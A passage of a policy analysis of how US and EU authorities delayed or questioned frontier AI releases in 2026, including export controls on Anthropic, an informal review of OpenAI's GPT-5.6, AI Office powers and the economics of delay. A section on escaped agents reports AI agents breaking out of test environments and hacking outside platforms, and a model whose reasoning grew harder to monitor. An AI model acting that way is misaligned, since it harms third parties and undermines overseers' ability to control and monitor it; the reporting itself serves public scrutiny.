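Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer aim than blocking a bypass. In his letter to the company, he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Those commitments were voluntary in form, but the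 government could now punish Anthropic for breaking them.

The government does poorly on one test for telling a stall from an honest question, because it did not explain in its first letter what would satisfy it. In a letter on 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access, how long that would take and who would decide. They also asked whether anyone had invited Anthropic to pause voluntarily before the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The timing of the order is easier to defend. The government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic attributes the order to Amazon's report, which the government learned of later.

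### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is doubtful whether either applies when someone abroad types a question to a model running in an American data centre.

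BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. A rule about military intelligence in particular countries is also an odd basis for excluding every foreigner, including Canadians.

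Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers and never its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. According to the essay, the government will probably reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of answers and training their own models on them. But in a similar case, the export rules do not count showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

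An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court very little time to settle a new question of law. By then the government had obtained a new safeguard and a set of promises. An order that might not survive a long lawsuit can still work if the government gets what it wants within three weeks.

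### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a limited preview for trusted partners, which began on 26 June at the government's request. The company had shared the partners' names with officials, and O'Brien reports that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick two days earlier. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman called the restriction bad news and wrote that the company had been planning to open the model to everyone that day.

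According to Quartz (2026), CAISI evaluated Sol, the most powerful version, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Officials were interested in Sol's abilities in programming, biology and cybersecurity. This is a nearly pure case of delay by questioning, since the model stayed off general sale while government staff asked about it and no law made OpenAI wait.

In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. It might therefore have released Sol cautiously even without the government's request, but Altman's post leaves little doubt that the request caused the delay.

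It is harder to find a security reason for holding back the whole family. The preview also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed competitively with GPT-5.5, which was already in use.

The customer list is the only change that OpenAI clearly made for the government. In its announcement, OpenAI describes extensive safeguards, including more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching for ways around them, but does not credit officials with any of this. Axios reported that the administration gave the company a "green light" on 8 July, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available the next day. The order of 2 June does not provide for a green light, or for officials to approve the customers of a model that its developer is ready to sell to everyone.

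OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including network defenders. It presented its cooperation as a short-term step towards a wider release and a repeatable process for later models.

### Why OpenAI did as it was asked

In June, OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government considered dangerous, so it hardly needed an explicit threat. Kessler made one in July, after GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale. When a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the president's order.

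For OpenAI, a forced withdrawal would probably have been worse than a late launch. Anthropic described the government's action as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Withdrawing a model disrupts customers who have built it into their work, while delaying a launch by two weeks interrupts no one. OpenAI could have launched on 26 June, waited for a letter and challenged it in court, perhaps successfully, but it would have had to switch the model off in the meantime.

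Both companies had also filed confidentially to go public, so a sudden shutdown would have been especially awkward. Anthropic's other disputes with the administration gave OpenAI another reason to stay on good terms with the government. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump had also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

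This doesn't prove that OpenAI gave way out of fear, since it wanted to influence the framework that the administration was still writing, and cooperating was a good way to do so. Developers had also let government staff test models before, and Anthropic says it has collaborated on such tests for nearly two years. But letting officials decide who may buy a model is a much larger concession than letting them test it, and OpenAI made that larger concession two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

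Meta also paused in Europe under the threat of an order, but the American threat was more credible because the government had already carried it out. Ignoring it also had more serious consequences, since the export control had led Anthropic to shut its models down worldwide.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and showed it to companies at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The order classifies the test of hacking abilities and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. A White House official nevertheless told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast everything unclassified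 (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what is known about its terms comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to the reporters of Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run.
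- The government has 30 days to review a model before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This gives the testers something close to the real product, but the company has to fix any problem they find just when it wants to launch.

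The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. If developers must keep a model from British testers until the Americans have finished, the institute will have less time to find problems before the model is released to the public.

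Secrecy also makes it hard to know how long later reviews have taken. The order does not require the government or the developer to announce a review or report its length. The public learned of GPT-5.6's delay on the first day because OpenAI announced it. If another company waits three weeks for officials to finish a review and doesn't disclose it, outsiders may assume the company had planned to launch on the later date.

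### A licence without the procedure

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, accused the administration of deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In its view, the government has taken control of the standards models must meet, who can use them early and when companies may release them.

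The charge also comes from people who normally want less regulation. A writer in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted in early June that the voluntary order would become an involuntary approval regime, and concluded after the GPT-5.6 announcement that it had. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, prefers to call the arrangement a system of soft compliance. She argues that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

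The description fits GPT-5.6 well, because a company wanted to sell a product, officials examined it, and the company waited for their approval. It fits the whole industry less well, because the framework leaves out open models and probably many less advanced closed ones.

In one respect, the arrangement gives companies less protection than a real licensing system. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down Oklo's reactor, it gave its reasons in writing and offered a hearing. A developer under the 2026 arrangement cannot appeal a refusal, because the government never formally refuses anything, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. But the waits in June and July lasted weeks, while Oklo's application spent 22 months at the commission.

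The administration has an argument for staying informal. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, though he expected further rules on frontier releases. A regulation that defined dangerous capabilities in June might have been out of date by the autumn, and a private letter is much quicker to write. But such a threat can also serve other purposes. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but secret criteria would make such abuse difficult to detect.

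Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The think tank would also let a president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the restriction is made public and courts can review it. Both accept that the government may need to stop a release, and object mainly to how it did so in June.

### Who benefits from secret rules

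On 9 September, 28 groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could entrench the biggest developers. According to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026), the White House had largely left those smaller companies out of its preview.

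The exclusion of open models weakens this argument somewhat. A laboratory that publishes its weights does not have to wait 30 days, while OpenAI and Anthropic may have to. The disadvantage is clearer for a small company whose closed model is approaching the frontier. The company does not know whether its next model will count as covered, so it cannot easily plan a launch date or tell investors when sales will start. The order lets developers ask the government about a model in development, but a company that has not seen the framework may not know what taking part would involve.

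The trusted partners may gain even more. A bank that can use a new model to find flaws in its software a month before its competitors has an advantage, and the government has published no criteria for choosing such partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends publishing criteria based on what an organisation does. It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would lengthen each review but give developers some assurance that someone outside the NSA had examined the evidence.

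## The EU AI Office: questions without a standstill

The White House has kept the framework for the American review of frontier models private, but the European Union's regulatory powers over the same companies are set out in a published law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. The Office can question a developer and test its models, and the Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market. But a developer does not need permission to release a model, and does not have to hold one back while answering questions.

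### From a question to a recall

The Commission has four main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The first two rows below are based on the official texts in the European Commission's *Article 91* and *Article 92*, and the other two on a summary by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
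| 91 | Request documents and information | When it needs them to assess whether the company complies with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | When the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the company to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Usually after a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding |
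| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |

A systemic risk is a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example if a developer loses control of one. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

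To check whether a company complies, the Office normally has to request information first, and it may evaluate a model only if the written answers fall short. It can skip the request when it investigates a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

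The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for the access, which can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for everything the company's employees can see, and can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

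PPC Land reports that models on the market before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027. The frontier models of late 2026 are all newer, so the exemption does not cover them.

### No clock to stop

The Act does not require companies to submit models for government review before launch, as Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* notes. The Commission therefore has no review clock to stop.

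Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. On 22 February the Office sends the developer an information request and allows four weeks for the reply. The developer releases the model on schedule and answers on 22 March. The Office finds the answers insufficient, gets access to the model on 5 April and identifies a serious problem on 3 May. By then the model has been on sale for nine weeks. If the Commission wants to fine the developer, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response, so it cannot normally impose the fine before 24 May. The 21-day minimum is the only fixed period in this example, and a real evaluation could take much longer.

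The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, which is the closest the AI Office comes to having a standstill. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that the company has, on the face of it, broken the Act.

An unanswered question alone would rarely justify such an order, because it does not show that serious damage is likely. A developer might also challenge the order in court, because the Commission set out the power in a procedural regulation that it adopted itself. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so an interim order only lets it do so sooner.

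### Simple requests and binding ones

When the Commission requests information under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Office may choose to hold a structured dialogue with the company first. The Commission does not have to tell the company what answer would satisfy it.

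The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Under EU competition law, which uses the same term, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The company must answer only if the Commission demands the information by formal decision.

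Article 91 obliges the company to answer any request. In practice, the Commission seems to be planning two steps. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying. But Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing a request is enough for a fine. Both may be right if the Commission can fine a silent company at once but intends to warn it first.

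According to Euractiv, a wrong answer is riskier than a late one. The company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it. A careful company therefore has good reason to take its time before answering.

### The letters of August 2026

Accounts of the first requests give different dates because the news came out in stages, but they almost certainly describe the same batch of letters. Mätzler says the Office sent them on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed them in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August. She posted about them that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) dates the Commission's confirmation to a press briefing on 1 September.

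The letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Most of the letters seem to have been about copyright, since Euractiv also reports more than 30 for the copyright questions alone. The copyright letters went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

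A smaller group, including some developers of the most advanced models, received questions about security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

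These questions are relevant to safety, and the Office could hardly have sent formal requests much earlier. It is harder to judge whether the Office allowed enough time, because the news reports do not give the deadline that each letter had to set.

The best-known developers may not have been among the first recipients. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. In mid-September, Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

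### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, and officials were already considering a more formal follow-up, according to a report carried by Euronext.

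The Commission later had reason to doubt that it was being told everything. In May, OpenAI models had escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the incident report that the AI Act required.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, the Office had sent both companies information requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The August letters covered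 the same subjects, so the requests to the two companies may have been versions of those letters.

By 24 November, nearly four months after the July disclosures, the Commission had put further questions to both companies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It was still trying to establish how many incidents had occurred, and it asked where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

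### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official cited the attack on Hugging Face, which also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

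The Commission also told Soares that a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks begins with a model's main training run and lasts until its retirement. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that models may fall under the Act even if their developers never release them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus on this. He told Soares that the Act is hard to apply to models that have never formally entered the market because it is a law about products.

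The Commission's case is strongest for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because testing is then part of preparing a product for that market. It is weaker for an experimental model meant only for use inside the laboratory.

The dispute probably matters less for questions than for stronger measures. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, and the Commission may request the information it needs to check that those models comply. The way a company contains its agents during tests is good evidence of how well it manages risk in general. But the Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can also say it has shut down the model in question and now uses a different one.

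### No sign of a delayed release

There is no public evidence that an AI Office request has delayed or limited a release, or kept a model out of the EU. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, which covers enforcement of the Act, reports the further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but no halted release.

OpenAI did not wait to release GPT-6 Astra, even though it reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The company treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring. The Commission's questions about models that are harder to monitor became public after the release.

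A company could still have delayed a European launch without saying so. The Commission has not published its letters and, according to Cornelißen, declined to say which model versions are available in the EU. Outsiders learned of Bard's delay because the Irish privacy regulator announced it.

The AI Office's new powers may have helped it get information. Before August, companies decided whether to give the EU access to their models. OpenAI did so in the spring, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then warned that once the Commission's powers began, it would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos model if necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Mythos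 5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic had already offered ENISA access before August, Agence Europe reports, so the warning may not be why ENISA got it.

### What a question is worth

A request can be worth sending even if it doesn't delay a release. Insufficient answers give the Office grounds to test a model, and the tests may reveal a problem that justifies a recall. On 11 September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A false answer can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be safe. Once a company has described its safeguards in writing, the Commission can hold it to that description after the next incident.

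But a developer that doubts the Commission will go that far has little reason to wait. It can sell its model while its lawyers prepare the answers, and may have replaced the model by the time the Office checks them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has called the requests "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act.

So far companies have had more reason to doubt that the Commission will act than to fear that it will. In November three civil society groups were still urging EU leaders, in an open letter, to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. In Washington in June, by contrast, OpenAI was dealing with a government that had just forced Anthropic to switch off two models. If the Commission kept one unsafe model off the market, companies would probably take its next questions much more seriously.

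The AI Office may also lack the staff to move quickly. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on safety, according to Agence Europe. The evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 more to monitor companies. These people have to read answers from more than 30 companies as well as test models. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

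### Getting inside the laboratories

Several proposals would help the Office learn about problems sooner. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The Office has planned a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, which suggests it is at least considering closer access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, though only days earlier it had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access. A company can reverse a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, so the Office would be safer relying on its own right of access.

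The November open letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, such as how much computing power they use and how their models performed in tests. Without that capacity, the Office will struggle to tell misleading answers from honest ones, and the threat of a fine for misleading answers will deter companies much less.

Martino Lena argues that access alone would not be enough, because developers make many judgements that look purely technical, such as when to stop testing, but can affect the risk they report. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, for instance, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, but another company could make the opposite one and report a lower risk. Martino Lena proposes that the Office list the points where such choices arise, publish the list, and require developers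 to explain each choice. The Office could then compare companies and ask about the choices that stand out.

Pandit proposes that regulators say in advance what they might demand after an incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. Such a restriction would be easier to impose than a recall, and the developer would know what it had to do to get it lifted.

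None of these measures would require a company to wait for the Office before a launch. Safety teams inside a laboratory would come closest, because they could examine a model before its release. If they found a serious danger and evidence of a breach a week before the launch, the Commission could use its interim powers to keep the model off the European market. An information request sent that week would probably still be unanswered on the day of the release.

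## What gives delay its force: the cases compared

The AI Office has sent questions to more than 30 companies without delaying any model, as far as outsiders can tell. Standard General's $8.6 billion merger expired after the FCC sent the company two information requests and a hearing order. The table compares one example from each of the nine regulatory settings on the features that might explain such different results.

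| Case | If the regulator says nothing | Standstill | Who controlled the clock | Delay | Applicant's own deadline | Way out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, FDA | Sale allowed 60 days after filing | Yes | FDA, by resetting it | 18 months | Christmas sales, not binding | Handing out tablets in trials | Withdrawal |
| New drugs at the FDA today | No sale | Yes | FDA, with goal dates | Median of 435 days for drugs approved late | Company's cash | Resubmission or hearing | 71 of 151 approved late |
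| Oklo, NRC | No licence | Yes | NRC | 22 months | None fixed | Department of Energy | Formal refusal |
| New medicines, EMA | No sale | Yes | EMA and the company | Average of 159 stopped days in 2025 | Company's cash | Withdrawal | Usually approval |
| Tegna, FCC | No transfer | Yes | FCC | 13 months | 22 May 2023 | None in time | Deal expired |
| Millennium Pipeline, New York | State loses its say after a year | Yes | New York, until FERC overruled it | 21 months to the state's denial | None fixed | Waiver ruling from FERC | Cleared to build |
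| Bard, Ireland | Launch allowed | No | Nobody | About a month | None fixed | Launching anyway | Launch with changes |
| GPT-5.6, US government | Launch allowed | No | Government, informally | 13 days | None fixed | Launching and risking an order | Launch |
| Frontier models, EU AI Office | Launch allowed | No | Nobody | None known | None fixed | Launching anyway | Questions continue |

The waits lasted from about five months to almost two years where the law imposed a standstill. Where it didn't, the longest wait in the table was about a month. Meta's eleven-month pause is an exception, but it affected only Europe, and the Irish regulator could have asked a court to stop Meta from using the posts.

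Who controls the clock seems to matter less. Oklo asked the NRC to pause its review, and many companies ask EMA for longer clock-stops, yet their products stayed off the market just as if the regulator had wanted the delay. An applicant with a fixed deadline of its own was worse off. Standard General had such a deadline and lost its whole deal, whereas Merrell missed a Christmas season but could still have sold thalidomide the following year.

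A regulator's delay has less force when the company has an alternative. Oklo eventually sought approval for its reactor from the Department of Energy, and Google could offer Bard elsewhere while the Irish regulator asked questions. By contrast, a company that wants to sell a drug to Americans has no other agency to apply to.

The nine cases suggest that a question has much more force when the company is not allowed to sell until it answers. They cannot establish how often delay works, and some of the applicants failed mainly because their evidence was weak.

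### The value of a day on the market

Under a standstill, a company loses a day's earnings for every day the regulator has not agreed, so the more a day on the market is worth, the more reason the company has to satisfy the regulator. Suppose a drug would earn $1 million a day, and the regulator would approve it 100 days sooner if the company accepted a stricter label that cost it $20 million in sales. The earlier approval is worth $100 million, so the company accepts the label. If the drug would earn only $100,000 a day, the earlier approval is worth $10 million, which is less than the label would cost, and the company is better off arguing.

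Without a standstill, the company can launch on time and risk a penalty. Let D be the number of days it must wait to satisfy the regulator, v the money it loses per day of waiting, p the chance of a penalty if it launches anyway, and F the size of that penalty. If waiting removes the risk, a company that cares only about money will wait only if the loss from waiting, vD, is less than the expected penalty, pF.

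Suppose the wait is 30 days and the expected penalty, pF, is $20 million. Delaying a product worth $500,000 a day costs $15 million, so the company waits. Delaying one worth $1 million a day costs $30 million, so the company launches. In this example, the company is more willing to ignore the regulator when the product is more valuable.

Every day is worth a great deal to AI companies, but that makes them easy to pressure only under a standstill. Neither the AI Act nor the American order of June 2026 imposes one.

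The model leaves out a lot. Waiting may not remove the risk, since the Irish regulator never declared Meta's training lawful, even after eleven months. If waiting only halves the chance of a penalty, the company should compare vD with half of pF. Companies also care about their reputations, and some of their leaders care about safety for its own sake.

### Thirteen days at Anthropic's prices

Anthropic's stock market filing gives rough numbers for v. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day over 92 days.

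The filing does not show how much of this a new model adds. If it adds 10%, a day on the market is worth $18.5 million, and a 13-day delay like OpenAI's costs about $240 million.

The 10% is only an assumption. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, but new customers and heavier use of older models may explain much of that growth. A new model can also lower what customers pay for the same work. Nolan reports that price cuts in new versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

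Lost revenue also differs from lost profit. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, $240 million in sales yields about $36 million in profit. The real loss would probably be larger than $36 million, because the company has to pay for most of its computers whether or not a new model is on sale. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, reports that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade and could not avoid about 80% of it. But some customers would buy two weeks later, which would reduce the loss.

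A delay costs more if it drives a big customer to a rival. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Each of the five is therefore worth an average of about $9 million a day in revenue, and a customer that left could stay away long after the delay ended.

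### A fine that lags behind growth

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover in the preceding year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Its maximum fine in 2026 is therefore about $138 million, less than the estimated cost of a 13-day delay.

| Revenue the new model adds | Cost of a 13-day delay | Cost of a 30-day delay | Delay that costs as much as the maximum fine |
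|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 million | $280 million | 15 days |
| 10% | $240 million | $550 million | 7 days |
| 20% | $480 million | $1.1 billion | 4 days |
| 50% | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | 1.5 days |

Under the 10% assumption, the company would wait only about a week even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine, and about 18 hours if the chance of that fine were one in ten.

The fine is so weak mainly because revenue has grown. If Anthropic were still earning its 2025 daily average, the maximum fine would equal about 110 days of delay. But its daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times higher, so the fine equals only about seven days. For any company whose new model adds 10% to revenue, the number of days is about 110 divided by how many times its revenue has multiplied since the year on which the fine is based.

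The calculation changes in January 2027 if the Commission counts back from the date of its decision, as it does in competition cases, because the maximum fine would then depend on revenue in 2026. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine $1.5 billion, eleven times the limit that applied a month earlier. At the annual rate of $80 billion that Sacra estimates for late October, that fine would equal about 69 days of delay. The number of days would start falling again if Anthropic kept growing.

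The fine also looks stronger if the company only has to delay its launch in Europe. If the EU provided a fifth of its sales, a day's delay there would cost $3.7 million, while the Commission would still base the fine on worldwide turnover. The maximum fine would then equal the cost of 37 days' delay. This fits what Google and Meta did when they held products back in Europe while continuing elsewhere. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and years may pass before a company has to pay.

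### Why a withdrawal is a better threat

An order to take a model off the market costs the company its current revenue from that model, whereas a fine may be set as a percentage of last year's revenue. The threat of such an order therefore grows as the company grows.

Suppose a developer can wait 13 days to launch a model, or launch now and risk an order withdrawing it for 19 days, which is how long Fable 5 was offline in June. If customers fall back on older models during the withdrawal, the developer loses some amount v on each of the 19 days. Waiting costs 13v and launching risks 19v, so waiting makes sense only if the chance of an order is above 13/19, or about 68%, whatever the value of v.

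A withdrawal probably does more damage per day than a late launch, since it disrupts existing customers. If the daily damage is five times as great, waiting makes sense once the chance of an order exceeds 14%. OpenAI could easily have thought the chance was that high in late June 2026, two weeks after the government used such an order against Anthropic.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The European Commission can also order a withdrawal, but it has never done so, and companies may think the chance that it will is close to zero.

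### Compared with the life of a model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days later on 1 September, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investment analysis. At that pace, if a regulator delays a model by 13 days and the next one still arrives on schedule, the delayed model loses about 15% of its time as the company's best. It loses 36% with a 30-day delay and all of it with a 12-week delay.

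Older forms of regulation would not fit this schedule. Oklo spent 22 months at the NRC, long enough for eight such intervals. No AI developer would accept that wait unless the law forced it to, and it would then probably submit a later, better model instead. A delay that is short by the standards of drug approval can therefore matter to an AI company, but only if the regulator can make the company wait.

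### Bargaining, waiting and persuading

Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) describes two people who take turns proposing how to divide something, and who value it less the longer they argue. The more patient one gets more. Suppose each round of talks reduces the value of a deal by 10% for a company and by 1% for a regulator. If the regulator makes the first offer, Rubinstein's formula gives it about 92% of the total. If both lose only 1% a round, the regulator gets about half.

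Rubinstein's bargaining model concerns dividing a sum of money, but it can also apply to a regulator and a company bargaining over safeguards and conditions. It fits a standstill well because neither side gains anything until they agree, but it fits a frontier AI release poorly because the developer can launch without an agreement.

In Rubinstein's model, the two sides also agree immediately, because each knows how patient the other is and can work out where the talks would end. A long delay therefore needs another explanation. One side may have misjudged the other, or the regulator may be waiting for evidence rather than a concession.

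Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) explains why a drug regulator might wait for more evidence. An agency that approves a bad drug cannot easily undo the harm or repair its reputation, but one that waits can still approve the drug later. The option to wait is therefore valuable, and the agency should keep using it until the information it expects to gain no longer justifies making patients and companies wait.

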